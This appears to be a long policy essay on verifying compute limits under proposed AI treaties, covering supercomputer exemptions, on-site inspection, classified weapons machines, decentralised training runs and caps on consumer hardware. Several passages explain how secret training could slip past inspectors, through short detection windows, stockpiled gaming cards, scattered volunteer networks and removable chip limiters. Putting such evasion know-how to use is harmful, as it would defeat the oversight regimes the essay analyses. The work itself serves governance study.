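Alps has trained a model well above the proposed ban's threshold without any change to its official purpose. This weakens the case a government could make against foreign inspection of its scientific supercomputers: they are already publicly owned, their users are mostly physicists and meteorologists, and inspection would intrude on national research for little gain. That case was reasonable for most supercomputers in 2015.

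Public ownership is not very reassuring either. The draft raises concerns about secret state projects as well as reckless companies, and an exemption for national laboratories would give those projects a legal place to operate. The United States could move AI development to Argonne, and China could do the same at one of its centres. Each would know that the other could do this, creating the kind of suspicion that chip consolidation is supposed to remove.

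### Exemption for machines without AI-capable chips

Exempting machines based on their chips is more promising, because an inspector can check the chips once instead of monitoring every job. ECMWF's computer is a good candidate. It would need to run for about ten months without interruption to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, and this would be easy to detect because it would stop Europe's weather forecasts.

Fugaku is a harder case because it has no GPUs but could still reach the limit. It has nearly 160,000 processors, each doing only about 1 per cent of the work of an H100. Ordinary processors are inefficient at training, so assuming half the rated speed is probably too generous, but even at a tenth, the machine would reach the limit in under two months. A better test than "no GPUs" would exempt a machine only if its chips were individually slow at AI arithmetic and the whole system would need, say, six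 months to reach the limit. That rule would exempt ECMWF's machine but not Fugaku.

Few new supercomputers will qualify for the exemption, because Intel has put circuits for AI arithmetic into its server processors since 2023 and RIKEN plans to use Nvidia GPUs in Fugaku's successor. Weather services also need some GPUs to run AI models such as AIFS. A treaty could keep exempting their old processors and have inspectors monitor only the new GPUs, which would limit the inspectors' work.

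### Relocation

Moving large scientific machines would achieve little, because inspectors already know where they are. It would also be slow, because the new site would need comparable power and cooling before anyone could switch the machine on. El Capitan, for example, fills 87 cabinets and draws about 30 megawatts under full load. Cooling can also depend on the location, as with the Alps supercomputer, which CSCS cools with water from Lake Lugano.

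ECMWF took about five years to move its data centre. Its member states chose Bologna as the new site in 2017, and operational forecasts moved there from Reading in England in October 2022. The draft treaty would give governments 120 days. Relocation makes sense mainly for small clusters in departments and offices, whose owners could use the chips remotely. If ECMWF's processors counted towards the treaty's limit, their total would be high enough to require relocation, but it would be more sensible to declare the Bologna hall a monitored facility than to move them.

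### Monitoring in place

The remaining option is to inspect the machines on site, which suits open research centres fairly well. They keep job logs, as university clusters do, and the Apertus training run left plenty of other evidence, including thousands of large data files and jobs that each queued the next one. CSCS also has a tool that tests each group of chips before a large job starts, and inspectors could add their own check at the same point. Administrators could tamper with it, so inspectors would still need independent readings of power and network traffic.

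AI training would be harder to distinguish from scientific computing than from inference, the running of finished models. For ordinary AI data centres, the draft suggests slowing the connections between chips, because training needs much faster connections than inference. A weather simulation also needs fast connections, because each chip calculates one patch of the atmosphere and has to exchange results at every step with the chips calculating neighbouring patches. The restriction would therefore cripple the simulation along with any hidden training.

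The draft also suggests limiting numerical precision. Inspectors could in principle allow 64-bit arithmetic and block the 16-bit and 8-bit modes that AI developers prefer. But training also works in 64 bits, only more slowly. El Capitan has a peak 64-bit speed of 2.79 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, so at half that speed it would take

10²⁴ ÷ (2.79 × 10¹⁸ × 0.5) ≈ 717,000 seconds, or about 8 days

to reach the ban, compared with 13 hours at 16 bits. That is a useful delay but no safeguard by itself. The restriction would also hurt forecasters, since ECMWF has run its physics-based model mostly in 32-bit arithmetic since 2021 to save time, and AIFS trains with a mixture of 16 and 32 bits.

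Inspectors of scientific machines would therefore rely more on reading job records and repeating samples of the work. Repeating a published climate simulation is straightforward, but repeating a pharmaceutical company's unpublished drug study would need confidentiality rules, which the draft outlines. Scientists would lose some privacy and computing time but keep their machines, and inspectors would have a real chance of noticing a run like Apertus in its first few days.

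### Keeping the forecasts running

Inspectors who could not verify how a machine was used could have it switched off. A chatbot company would lose revenue, but shutting down ECMWF's computers in Bologna over a dispute about log files could degrade storm warnings in dozens of countries. ECMWF produces forecasts four times a day, and *Beyond Resolution* notes that ECMWF's physics-based system is still the backbone of European medium-range forecasting and supplies the starting conditions at the edges of national weather models.

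A treaty could avoid this by having operators suspend research jobs during a dispute and run only the scheduled forecasts, using code that inspectors had already examined. Forecast jobs are unusually easy to check because they start at fixed times, run for about the same time each day and produce results that thousands of people see within hours. If inspectors still wanted the machine shut down, the treaty could require them to wait until a backup was ready.

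A weather service could keep a copy of AIFS, an AI forecasting model, as a backup on an exempt cluster of 16 H100s, because the model needs little hardware to run. It could not replace the main computer for long, because each forecast starts from an estimate of the current weather that the conventional system assembles from satellite, balloon and ground-station observations.

Even routine inspections would need planning, because staff would have to install cameras and meters on one part of the machine while another part produced the forecasts. ECMWF's computer consists of four separate clusters partly so that its engineers can do maintenance this way. A weather service with one small machine would need a neighbouring service to produce its forecasts during the work.

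### Machines that run classified weapons simulations

The United States stopped underground nuclear tests in 1992 and has since relied on computers to judge whether its ageing warheads still work. The Department of Energy's *NNSA and Livermore Lab achieve milestone with El Capitan* places the El Capitan supercomputer in the programme that does this work. The programme began in 1995, and the National Nuclear Security Administration now runs it. El Capitan simulates how manufacturing flaws and hostile environments affect a weapon, according to officials in Nextgov's *El Capitan supercomputer is ready to handle nuclear stockpile and AI workflows* (2025). It also supports work on two new warheads, the W87-1 and the W93.

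Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2024) listed "intelligent AI assistants trained on classified data" among El Capitan's future tasks. Developers could adapt an existing model on a modest amount of text without reaching 10²² FLOP. Above that level, the technical body could examine the classified training data, and an inspector representing China would have to approve the run. No American or Chinese government would agree to give the other country such oversight of its classified work. Inspectors from countries without nuclear weapons would raise a further problem, since the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear powers from helping those countries acquire such weapons.

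Scher and colleagues anticipate some of this. They would let sensitive sites use more automated checks and give foreigners less physical access, though they acknowledge that other countries might think this unfair. They also point to the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, under which inspectors could wait outside a former missile factory and weigh or X-ray vehicles leaving it but could not go in. They concede in their draft that watching a data centre from outside would give only "some clues".

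Inspectors would have few good clues that El Capitan was training a banned model. A meter on its power supply would show that the machine was busy, but a weapons simulation and a training run can both keep it busy. At the efficiency of the Apertus run, it would reach the banned amount of training in about 20 hours, so inspectors would have less than a day to become suspicious and get someone to act. They also couldn't rely on catching the finished model as it left the building, because a model with 70 billion weights fits on a portable drive, and a laboratory could keep using it on its classified network.

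Ideally, a device would examine the secret work and report only whether it obeyed the rules. From 1996 to 2002 the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on similar equipment for nuclear inspections, which would measure plutonium from weapons and show only whether it met agreed criteria. They built prototypes but never used them in inspections. A supercomputer running millions of lines of secret code would be harder to check than a container of plutonium, and each government would suspect that the device leaked secrets or hid violations.

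Governments could at least agree on how much hardware to keep in classified supercomputers. Inspectors could visit a new machine before it held any secrets, count and identify its chips, and seal the cabinets. El Capitan had a period when this would have been possible. Tom's Hardware reported in 2024 that the laboratory would run one more full-scale public benchmark before moving the machine to a classified network. On later visits, inspectors could check the seals while the computer was off and its storage disconnected. This would prevent a laboratory from secretly doubling the number of chips in the machine, but it would not show what the existing chips were doing.

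The treaty could then cap the number of AI-capable chips that each nuclear power keeps in classified machines. A cap of 1,000 H100-equivalents would make a banned run take more than three weeks and would hide about a fortieth of El Capitan's capacity from inspectors. The rest of the machine could do unclassified research under full monitoring. The laboratory already separates the two kinds of work to some extent. AMD's *El Capitan Takes Exascale Computing to New Heights* describes a smaller sister machine, Tuolumne, that serves unclassified science.

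Weapons scientists would have to do most of their secret work on slower processors, as they did until recently. Los Alamos still has a weapons computer without GPUs, Crossroads, but its benchmark speed is less than a fiftieth of El Capitan's. Crossroads' Intel processors also include AI circuits that might put it over a cap of 1,000 by themselves, so engineers would have to disable those circuits or leave out some of the processors. The United States would give up an advantage it has just paid for. It would want the same limits on Chinese machines, but China no longer enters its fastest ones in the public rankings. If neither government accepted a cap, each would have to tolerate tens of thousands of uninspected AI chips in the other's weapons laboratories.

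## What has been trained on scattered small hardware

A supercomputer can train a large model because fast cables connect its chips. The hardware that a treaty might exempt sits in homes, offices and laboratories, connected only by the internet. If its owners could still train a powerful model together, limiting the size of each cluster would achieve much less. Several groups have publicly tried this kind of decentralised training, mostly because they want people outside the large companies to be able to build AI.

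### Why slow links are a problem

In ordinary training, every machine holds a copy of the model and uses its share of the text to calculate how each weight should change. The machines then average their changes and update their copies before the next step. The changes amount to about as much data as the model. Chips in a data centre exchange tens or hundreds of gigabytes a second, and a step can take less than a second. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, estimate that a single exchange for a model with billions of weights would take tens of minutes over a home connection.

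Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) gives a larger example, DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights. A typical home connection uploads about 60 megabits a second. At 32 bits per weight, counting data both sent and received, each exchange would take

2 × 671 × 10⁹ × 32 ÷ (60 × 10⁶) ≈ 716,000 seconds, or about 8 days.

The model needed about 235,000 exchanges, so training it this way would take some 5,000 years.

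Newer methods skip most of the exchanges. With DiLoCo, published in 2023, each site can train alone for up to 500 steps before the sites combine their results, with only a small loss of quality. Developers also compress what they send. Another approach splits the model so that each machine holds a few layers and passes its results to the next. This lets a card take part even if its memory can't hold the whole model. Splitting suits large models because doubling a model's width doubles the traffic but quadruples the computation.

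These savings make training less efficient. Epoch AI reports that going from one site to eight with DiLoCo harms the model's performance as much as cutting the training computation by a third. If that trend continued, training across 10,000 sites would take about six times as much computation as training in one data centre to get the same result.

### Runs on data-centre chips

In 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 on up to 14 machines with eight H100s each. Each machine trained separately for about 38 minutes at a time, then spent about eight minutes exchanging updates with the others.

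*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger run by the company Covenant AI. Anyone with at least eight B200s could join, and a blockchain-based scheme rewarded useful work. Up to 20 participants contributed at once, and at least 70 contributed over the whole run. They trained for 20 minutes at a time, compressed their updates more than 146-fold and exchanged them in about 70 seconds, so the chips were computing for about 94.5 per cent of the time.

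Covenant-72B scored 67.1 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in a data centre on nearly twice as much text, scored 65.6 per cent, though it did better on some tests of everyday reasoning. Among earlier decentralised models, INTELLECT-1 scored 32.7 per cent and Consilience, a 2025 model with 40 billion weights, scored 24.2 per cent, no better than guessing among four answers. The newsletter *ImportAI 449* (2026) said that people would have been pleased with Covenant-72B in 2023 or 2024 but might find it "a bit old fashioned" in 2026.

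Covenant-72B is weak evidence about what small hardware can train. Cruz points out in *Orion-100B* that each participant needed a machine that rents for about $50 an hour, which almost nobody can afford. That machine also exceeds the MIRI draft's limit, so no participant would have been exempt. An INTELLECT-1 participant with eight H100s would have been exempt, but linking the machines for a shared run would still have broken the draft's rules.

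Cruz's company, Macrocosmos, cut the cost of taking part to about $1.25 an hour by splitting Orion-100B, a model with 100 billion weights, among 16 machines with one A100 each. Three of these 16-machine groups, in five American data centres, trained at about 65 per cent of the speed of chips in one building. Macrocosmos stopped after two days because of the cost, so the run tested the method but did not produce a useful model. The company plans to add gaming cards later.

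*Pretraining A Large Language Model using Distributed GPUs* (2026) describes a run closer to the size of an exempt cluster. Its researchers trained a model with 2 billion weights on 16 separate L40S cards, the data-centre counterpart of the RTX 4090. Sixteen of these cards would be exempt even in one room.

### Runs on gaming cards

The best evidence about gaming cards comes from Pluralis-8B, a model with 8.6 billion weights. The company Pluralis Research and outside contributors trained it from 14 May to 23 June 2026. Avraham and colleagues excluded nearly all data-centre chips to make the test as hard as possible. Contributors supplied 330 machines over the 40 days, about 60 at a time, and machines joined or left nearly 1,300 times. Per unit of rated computing power, the network processed 63 per cent as much text as an H100 cluster.

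Much of this hardware was unlike an ordinary gaming PC. RTX 4090s and 5090s made up 55 per cent of the contributed machines over the whole run but only about 40 per cent by late June, when the L40S had become the most common card. Pluralis also ran about 44 machines itself, and the 24 that handled the first and last layers supplied 30 per cent of the network's computing power. Contributors needed at least 80 GB of main memory, and the median machine had 504 GB, far more than people buy for games, so many of the cards were probably in servers. This fits Pluralis' *What is Agora?*, which lists home GPUs, cloud machines and small commercial operators among the participants.

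Avraham and colleagues judged the model by its training loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token. The loss stayed only slightly worse than that of a comparison run in a data centre, so scattering the hardware did little harm. The loss does not indicate how well the model would do on an exam, however. A successor, Pluralis-13B, followed in September 2026 as a test of new software and was trained on only 62.4 billion tokens.

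A competition produced a stronger model. Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B* describes how participants worked separately for 70 days in mid-2026 to improve a shared model, with each winning version becoming the starting point for the next. The best version scored 75.3 per cent on MMLU, eight points above Covenant-72B, with less than an eighth as many weights. Participants chose their own hardware, which Dendrite Holdings does not describe, so the model could have been trained on gaming cards or in large data centres.

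### How close the runs have come

The table compares the joint runs with the draft treaty's training limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. The figures for INTELLECT-1 and Pluralis-8B are published totals, and the others are calculated at six operations per weight per token.

| Run | Chips at one time | Weights | FLOP | Share of 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | Up to 112 H100s | 10 billion | 6 × 10²² | 6% |
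| Covenant-72B (2026) | Up to about 160 B200s | 72 billion | 4.8 × 10²³ | 48% |
| Orion-100B (2026) | 48 A100s | 100 billion | 7 × 10²⁰ | 0.07% |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | About 105 gaming, workstation and L40S cards | 8.6 billion | 3.1 × 10²² | 3% |
| Pluralis-13B (2026) | Mixed | 13 billion | 5 × 10²¹ | 0.5% |

The published batch sizes and round lengths imply that Covenant-72B trained for about 80 days, so another three months would have taken it past the limit. The Pluralis-8B network would have needed more than three and a half years to pass it. Even so, Pluralis-8B used three times the computation that the draft would allow without inspectors' approval.

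All these runs are small by the standards of leading AI companies. The largest known training runs used about a thousand times as much computation as Covenant-72B, though most of Anthropic's 2026 models used at most about 200 times as much.

Further training of existing models may suit scattered hardware better. Prime Intellect made INTELLECT-2 by using more than 800 machines to improve an existing model with 32 billion weights. The model attempted problems and learned from the results. The machines generating the attempts did four times as much computation as those updating the model, and they needed to communicate much less. The draft's limit for further training is ten times lower, at 10²³ FLOP.

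### Epoch AI's projection

In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralised runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about twentyfold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. If both trends held, decentralised training would catch up in about five and a half years.

Epoch AI doubts that the networks could attract enough hardware to catch up this decade. Its comparisons with Folding@home and Bitcoin suggest that they could grow 30 to 3,000 times larger. Folding@home, the lower comparison, is a volunteer project that simulates proteins. At its peak speed of 2.43 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, it would perform about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a hundred days. Bitcoin miners, the higher comparison, own equipment worth about $30 billion, which would pay for a data centre able to train a model with 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

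The projection assumes that developers can combine methods that few people have tested together or at scale. It also assumes that companies keep enlarging their own training runs and that decentralised projects can recruit openly, and a treaty would change both. If it stopped companies' runs from growing, decentralised runs that grew twentyfold a year would close a thousandfold gap in a little over two years. But a banned project could not advertise for volunteers as Folding@home did.

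Growth in 2026 has been slower than the trend. The largest runs that Epoch AI counted in 2025 used up to 6 × 10²³ FLOP, so twentyfold growth would have produced a run of about 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2026. Covenant-72B fell well short of that, and the Orion and Pluralis runs that followed were much smaller. Computers at 612 internet addresses tried to join the Pluralis-8B run and two-thirds never got in, so a shortage of volunteers did not keep it small.

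For the exemption, whether scattered hardware can exceed the draft's training limit matters more than whether it can match the leading companies. A network as powerful as Folding@home at its peak would still be behind those companies, but in 100 days it could exceed the limit twentyfold.

### What the same chips could do later

As training methods improve, sixteen H100s will produce a more capable model with 10²⁴ FLOP, but the training run will still take about two years. Scher and colleagues cite a threefold yearly gain in training efficiency, while *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) puts it at about sixfold.

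Suppose someone starts the two-year run two years after the treaty takes effect, using the methods available then. Measured by what today's methods would need for the same result, it would equal

10²⁴ × 3² = 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP at the threefold rate, or

10²⁴ × 6² = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the sixfold rate.

The first figure is more than the Swiss universities used for the larger Apertus model. The second is on the scale of GPT-4 and Llama 3, and the methods would be better than those their developers had.

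The same gain can be expressed as a shorter training time or a lower hardware limit:

| Yearly gain | Gain after two years | Time for 16 H100s to match today's 10²⁴ FLOP | Limit that would keep this time at two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 9 times | 81 days | 1.8 H100s |
| Sixfold | 36 times | 20 days | 0.44 H100s |

To stay equally strict, the limit would have to fall to about one RTX 5090 (0.42 of an H100) per owner after two years at the sixfold rate, or after about three years and four months at the threefold rate.

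Both rates may be too high under a treaty, because AI companies could no longer test new methods in large training runs. Outsiders also don't automatically share in the companies' progress. Covenant-72B came about two and a half years after Llama 2 70B and performed about as well with a little over half the computation. At the threefold rate, it would have needed less than a tenth. Differences in training data and the inefficiency of training over slow links may explain part of the shortfall.

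Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of normal progress. The authorities might have little time to respond to another advance of that size.

### Restricting research to spare home computers

For this reason, Scher and colleagues conclude that home computers can stay exempt only if governments restrict research into better training methods. The draft would also restrict research that makes the treaty harder to verify, which would probably include new work on decentralised training. Training runs above 10²² FLOP could use only approved techniques.

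The MIRI researchers admit that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea". They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, and would check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering. Supervising these people would be far easier than inspecting millions of homes, and governments already restrict some research on nuclear and chemical weapons.

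One objection to restricting research is that it moves the burden from hardware owners to researchers. A laboratory that surrenders its chips can still use them remotely, but a researcher whose subject becomes illegal has to change subjects. Enforcement would involve monitoring what people study and publish, even if they own no chips. The restrictions would also come too late for some methods, since Avraham and colleagues have already released their code.

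The burden is easier to justify if the restrictions only have to slow progress, rather than stop it. If they reduced the yearly gain to 1.5-fold, an equally strict hardware limit would take about nine years to shrink to one RTX 5090. But a single advance as large as the transformer would shorten that time by nearly five years.

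## Plan A and the combined power of consumer devices

The MIRI draft would restrict research into better training methods so that home computers could stay exempt. Plan A would also leave home computers alone, but it would make AI research public. The AI Futures Project released this scenario on 9 July 2026 as a recommendation, not a forecast. In it, the United States and China make a deal in 2029 and let AI become more capable at a pace they set together. They pause in the mid-2030s, when AI is about as capable as the most brilliant humans. The AI Futures Project calls the balance between the two countries "mutually assured compute destruction" because each could disable the other's AI chips but would expect to lose its own.

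### Which chips Plan A would track

Scott Alexander explains Plan A's chip rules on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He supports the plan and contributed some of the writing, though he is not listed as an author. Under the rules he describes, chip factories, their customers and data centres would all have to register with the government and accept inspections. A customer such as Google would need permission to resell its chips. Data centres that train AI would also have to publish basic facts, such as the size of their training runs, and prove that they were running the code they had declared.

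Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) reports Plan A's estimate that 98.5 per cent of existing chips would be found. Most are in data centres too large to hide, and the rest would be traced through the sales records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. The two governments would move the chips to licensed data centres that each could audit. Alexander thinks the monitoring technology would take one or two years to prepare. David (in Somerville), a self-described non-expert, writes in *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026) that the tools are not ready, so a treaty signed today would probably mean shutting data centres down at first.

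The missing 1.5 per cent would be 225,000 of the 15 million H100-equivalents that existed in January 2026, enough to fill 14,000 of the clusters that MIRI would exempt. At half their rated speed, those chips could perform 10²⁷ FLOP in about three and a half months. Plan A assumes that a cheating government would hide that many chips and use them to train military AI. It calculates that the secret project would still need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

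Plan A can ignore consumer devices partly because it already tolerates this much hidden hardware. It is meant to keep monitored projects far ahead of secret ones, while MIRI worries about the absolute number of unmonitored chips.

Under Plan A, nobody would have to register a phone or laptop. Alexander's rule of thumb is that an H100 costs $40,000, so a cheaper device does not contain one. That rule does not help with gaming cards, which cost far less but can still train AI. Alexander also does not mention a minimum number of AI chips below which the rules would not apply. A university laboratory with four H100s might therefore have to give them up under Plan A but could keep them under MIRI's treaty, which is stricter in most other ways.

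### Five to ten per cent of the world's devices

Plan A estimates that training one frontier model on consumer hardware would require linking together 5 to 10 per cent of the world's phones and computers. Alexander concedes that the Chinese government might just manage to enlist that many, but not in secret.

Alexander does not say how large a training run the estimate assumes. For comparison, Parekh (2026), in *AI Loops 101 (Part 3)*, repeats a New York Times figure of nearly 10²⁷ calculations for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. People use several billion phones and computers, so 5 to 10 per cent would be hundreds of millions of devices. If 500 million of them trained such a model in 100 days, each would have to contribute

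10²⁷ ÷ (5 × 10⁸ × 8.64 × 10⁶ seconds) ≈ 2.3 × 10¹¹ useful operations a second.

That is about a thousandth of an RTX 5090's rated speed, which is believable for an average device after losses from slow connections and idle time. But anyone assembling a network would choose faster devices. The table shows how many RTX 5090s could do the same work in 100 days at half their rated speed. The figure for cards in separate homes extrapolates Epoch AI's trend for the inefficiency of scattered training well beyond anything developers have tested.

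| Training run | RTX 5090s in one data centre | RTX 5090s in separate homes |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP (more than most 2026 Claude models) | 110,000 | 1.8 million |
| 10²⁷ FLOP (about GPT-6 Astra) | 1.1 million | 32 million |

Even 32 million cards would be under 1 per cent of the world's devices. A real network would need more machines, because few homes have a card that fast. Still, the share of devices makes the task look harder than it is.

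The argument about secrecy still holds after this correction. A government could not quietly recruit a million gamers. If it hijacked their computers with malware, owners would notice the noise and the electricity bills, and security researchers would probably find the software. But a government could avoid recruiting anyone by buying the cards itself. In that case the first column applies, and its figures are within the range of stockpiles that IAPS considered possible. Plan A's estimate is good evidence that other people's devices are safe to leave alone, but it does not address cards that a government stockpiles in a warehouse.

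### Public research and private hardware

The estimate also depends on training methods. If training efficiency improved threefold each year, as MIRI's sources suggest, then after two years training a model as capable as today's best would take only about 0.6 to 1.1 per cent of the world's devices. Frontier models would also keep improving at first, so models trained on home computers would have to match a higher level of capability. Once Plan A paused frontier development in the mid-2030s, they could start to catch up.

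Publishing the research would help people training AI on unmonitored hardware. According to backslashN, the reasoning is that Plan A could safely publish better methods because every cluster large enough to exploit them would be monitored. Anthropic's disclosure about its modest training runs weakens that reasoning, since smaller clusters could match those runs.

Readers argued about this under the AI Futures Project's announcement on LessWrong. One expected researchers to find a way to build superhuman AI on modest hardware, and wanted penalties comparable to American secrecy rules for military radar for anyone who spread such knowledge. One of the plan's authors replied that restricting speech would probably make it harder for the public to assess AI's risks, but was open to stricter rules if they had political support. Others pointed out that Plan A does try to slow algorithmic progress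 and would get most of its advances from more chips.

Another participant thought that about 90 per cent of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of computing power. If so, small laboratories are unlikely to make the breakthrough, and inspectors would see most of the relevant experiments. If that estimate is wrong, Plan A's exemption for home computers is more fragile than MIRI's, because anyone with a gaming card could read about the new method.

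### If consumer hardware doubles

The exemption depends on how much consumer hardware is produced. If production seemed likely to reach about twice its present level, Plan A suggests that governments might have to limit production, redesign the chips so they cannot train AI, or do both. Alexander expects this point to arrive in the mid-2030s at current growth rates, or earlier if advanced AI causes an economic boom.

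His date implies growth of about 8 per cent a year, which is roughly right even for computing power. Between the RTX 4090 and the RTX 5090, the performance of Nvidia's top gaming card rose by about 11 per cent a year. If Nvidia sold the same number of top cards each year, the combined power of each year's sales would double in six and a half years.

Doubling seems a strange trigger, however. Twice as much hardware would halve the share of devices needed for a frontier run, from 5–10 per cent to 2.5–5 per cent, which is still far too many to enlist secretly. A threefold yearly improvement in training methods would also halve it in less than eight months. Officials can count production at a few factories, though, whereas experts disagree about the efficiency of training. A better trigger would combine both in a regular estimate of how many consumer devices it would take to match the most capable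 AI that the treaty allows.

### Tradable limits on production

Under cap-and-trade, which governments already use for pollution, the authorities would set a total and issue permits that add up to it. A manufacturer would need permits for the computing power of the ordinary chips it sold, but not for redesigned chips. It could buy more permits from a company that had some to spare.

Suppose a permit cost $1 for each trillion 16-bit operations a second. An RTX 5090 would then need $419 of permits at its higher rating, while a phone capable of 2 trillion would need $2. Gamers, video editors and people who run AI models at home would therefore pay far more than phone owners. If governments auctioned the permits, they could return the money to the public. If they gave the permits to manufacturers, prices would still rise because permits would be scarce, and the manufacturers would keep much of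 the increase.

Alexander says buyers would "just pay the tax", but a tax adds a fixed cost and lets sales grow with demand, while a cap limits sales. If demand increased tenfold under a cap, the price of a permit could rise until many people could not afford a fast computer. One of his readers at Astral Codex Ten feared that her husband would never again be able to buy a useful home computer. That is unlikely under a cap at twice today's output, but prices could become a serious complaint.

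The cap would also need to apply in every country that makes chips. Otherwise manufacturers could move production, and the countries with a cap would pay higher prices without reducing the world's supply.

### Chips that cannot train AI

Redesigning the chips is the more attractive option for owners, if it works. Several readers doubted that it would, because graphics and AI both consist largely of multiplying and adding grids of numbers, so a chip that could not do this arithmetic could not draw a game either. Others replied that the chip only has to be bad at AI, and one thought that restricting developers to graphics cards would make training ten times more expensive. The IAPS study suggests a smaller increase in cost, because gaming cards are slower at training but also far cheaper.

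Nvidia reduced the AI performance of the RTX 5090 D without removing graphics cores. But a much larger reduction would hurt games, which now use AI to sharpen images and generate frames, and would slow down existing AI models that people run at home.

Another approach is to limit the fast links between chips, which *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) identifies as an important point for verification and enforcement. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* describes chips with a built-in list of the other chips they may connect to, which would cap the size of a cluster. This could make a warehouse of gaming cards much less useful. It would do less to prevent training across scattered homes, because Pluralis and others have already trained models over ordinary internet connections. Blocking those connections too would make a computer useless to most people.

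*Keep the Future Human* also describes metering, in which a chip does a licensed amount of training or inference and then stops until someone renews the licence. On a home computer, the chip would have to distinguish training from a long video-editing job, or else meter everything. It would also have to contact whoever issued the licences. One reader said this kind of control over their own machine scared them more than registration did.

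Nvidia has tried a milder restriction. In 2021 it halved the speed at which some gaming cards could mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum, so that more of them would go to gamers. Within weeks, Nvidia accidentally released a test version of its driver software that removed the limit, and programmers later found ways around it. A restriction in the silicon would be harder to remove than one in software, but a state could employ better engineers than the miners had.

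Manufacturers would pay for the redesign first and then pass most of the cost on to buyers. Owners would also lose the ability to train their own small models, unless the chips allowed a modest amount of training.

### Surveillance and controlled medicines

Critics called Plan A an "Orwellian dystopia" and a "global panopticon". Alexander replied that the rules resemble those for controlled medicines such as Xanax. Factories and pharmacies register, accept inspections and guard against theft, while most other people notice nothing. A month's supply still costs only about $14. He guessed that Plan A would move the chip industry from about the 50th percentile of American industries for annoying regulation to about the 95th. He pointed out that in January 2026 the Trump administration had imposed identity checks on chip customers, security certification and laboratory testing, and hardly anyone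 had objected.

The comparison suits chip factories, which are fewer than medicine factories and belong to larger companies, but it works less well further down the supply chain. A patient needs a prescription to buy a controlled medicine, and the pharmacy records each sale in a database that doctors across the state can consult. Applying the same rules to graphics cards would create the licensing that Alexander promises to avoid. He also says that the medicine rules cause patients to miss prescriptions and produce "occasional crippling shortages", so they burden patients as well as companies. Medicines also get used up, whereas a graphics card works for years and its owner can sell it.

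Cold remedies containing pseudoephedrine are a closer comparison for consumer chips. Americans could buy them freely, but some people collected enough packets to make methamphetamine. Since 2006, buyers have had to show identification and sign a logbook, and the law has limited how much they can buy in a month. Nobody searches homes for cold tablets, which supports Alexander's view that such rules need not create a police state. But the government did start requiring records of an ordinary purchase, because people could combine small, harmless quantities into a dangerous amount.

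The most serious surveillance objection concerns inspectors' access to data centres and has little to do with registering chips. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the AI Futures Project's scenario, argues that this access would let governments read almost everything people asked AI to do. Plan A does provide for consumer services that keep no record of users' requests, but the critic says it caps them at 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide, while up to 100 billion could run without that protection. The critic also sees nothing in the plan that would stop a government from abandoning the promise of privacy.

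After 2030, Plan A would ban the training of new open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. This would make the hardware exemption less valuable, because people could keep their gaming cards and the models they already had but would have to use the monitored data centres for newer AI. Alexander accepts that the ban is a real loss of freedom but denies that it is surveillance, since nobody would search home computers for forbidden models.

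In reply to the critique, one of Plan A's authors said that the alternatives would be worse for surveillance, because fewer companies and countries would control advanced AI, and that Plan A would still work reasonably well without the ban on open-weight models and with much more private computing. If so, Plan A should drop the ban and allow much more private computing, which would meet much of the objection without exempting any more hardware.

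### Whether owners can rely on it

Some of Alexander's readers worried more about future restrictions than present ones, and one wanted a permanent exemption for anything that runs from an ordinary 120-volt socket. That socket supplies about 1,800 watts, enough for three RTX 5090s or two 700-watt H100s, before counting the rest of the computer. The rule would be easy to understand, and each owner would stay far below MIRI's limit of 16 H100s. But chips compute more per watt with every generation, so the combined computing power of exempt homes would keep growing, which Plan A's condition is meant to prevent.

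Another reader expected regulators to keep broadening the definition of an AI chip as manufacturers designed around it. A defender of the plan had argued that an arbitrary line can work, since American food inspectors allow an average of three rodent hairs in 100 grams of apple butter but not four. The critic replied that nobody makes money by adding rodent hair. Under export controls, Nvidia did design its gaming cards for China to score just below the limit, as the critic would expect of manufacturers. The prediction about regulators has less support, because they tightened the rules on memory but did not extend them to ordinary computers.

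People who already own a computer have fairly good reason to feel safe, since both of Plan A's later measures would apply to new production. A treaty could reassure them further by promising that any device sold before a change would stay exempt for life. This would be easy to keep to as old hardware wore out, unless a breakthrough in training made the cards already in people's homes dangerous. However, the promise would encourage people to stockpile cards before a cap began.

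Future buyers have less assurance. Officials would decide when production was "on track" to double, and they could be wrong or act for other reasons. The governments that made the promise might also no longer be in power. Friedman reports in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Plan A's authors see a roughly 48 per cent chance that the deal will collapse or be seriously impaired within ten years. If the deal began in 2029, the condition on consumer hardware would probably apply within that period.

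*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, a more immediate proposal by Larsen and Dean (2026), asks AI companies to disclose how they use their chips and to devote less computing power to making models more capable. It does not involve consumer hardware. Restrictions on home computers would come much later, if at all, so there is time to put the trigger into law. Governments could publish the calculation every year, require a vote before imposing a cap and give buyers several years' notice.

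## What it would cost to draw the line lower

Plan A would leave today's home computers alone, and the MIRI draft would exempt anyone with up to 16 H100-equivalents. A government that thought this too risky could lower the limit to 8, to 1, or to a single high-end gaming card. Each step would make secret training harder, but it would also affect more people, most of whom have nothing to do with developing AI.

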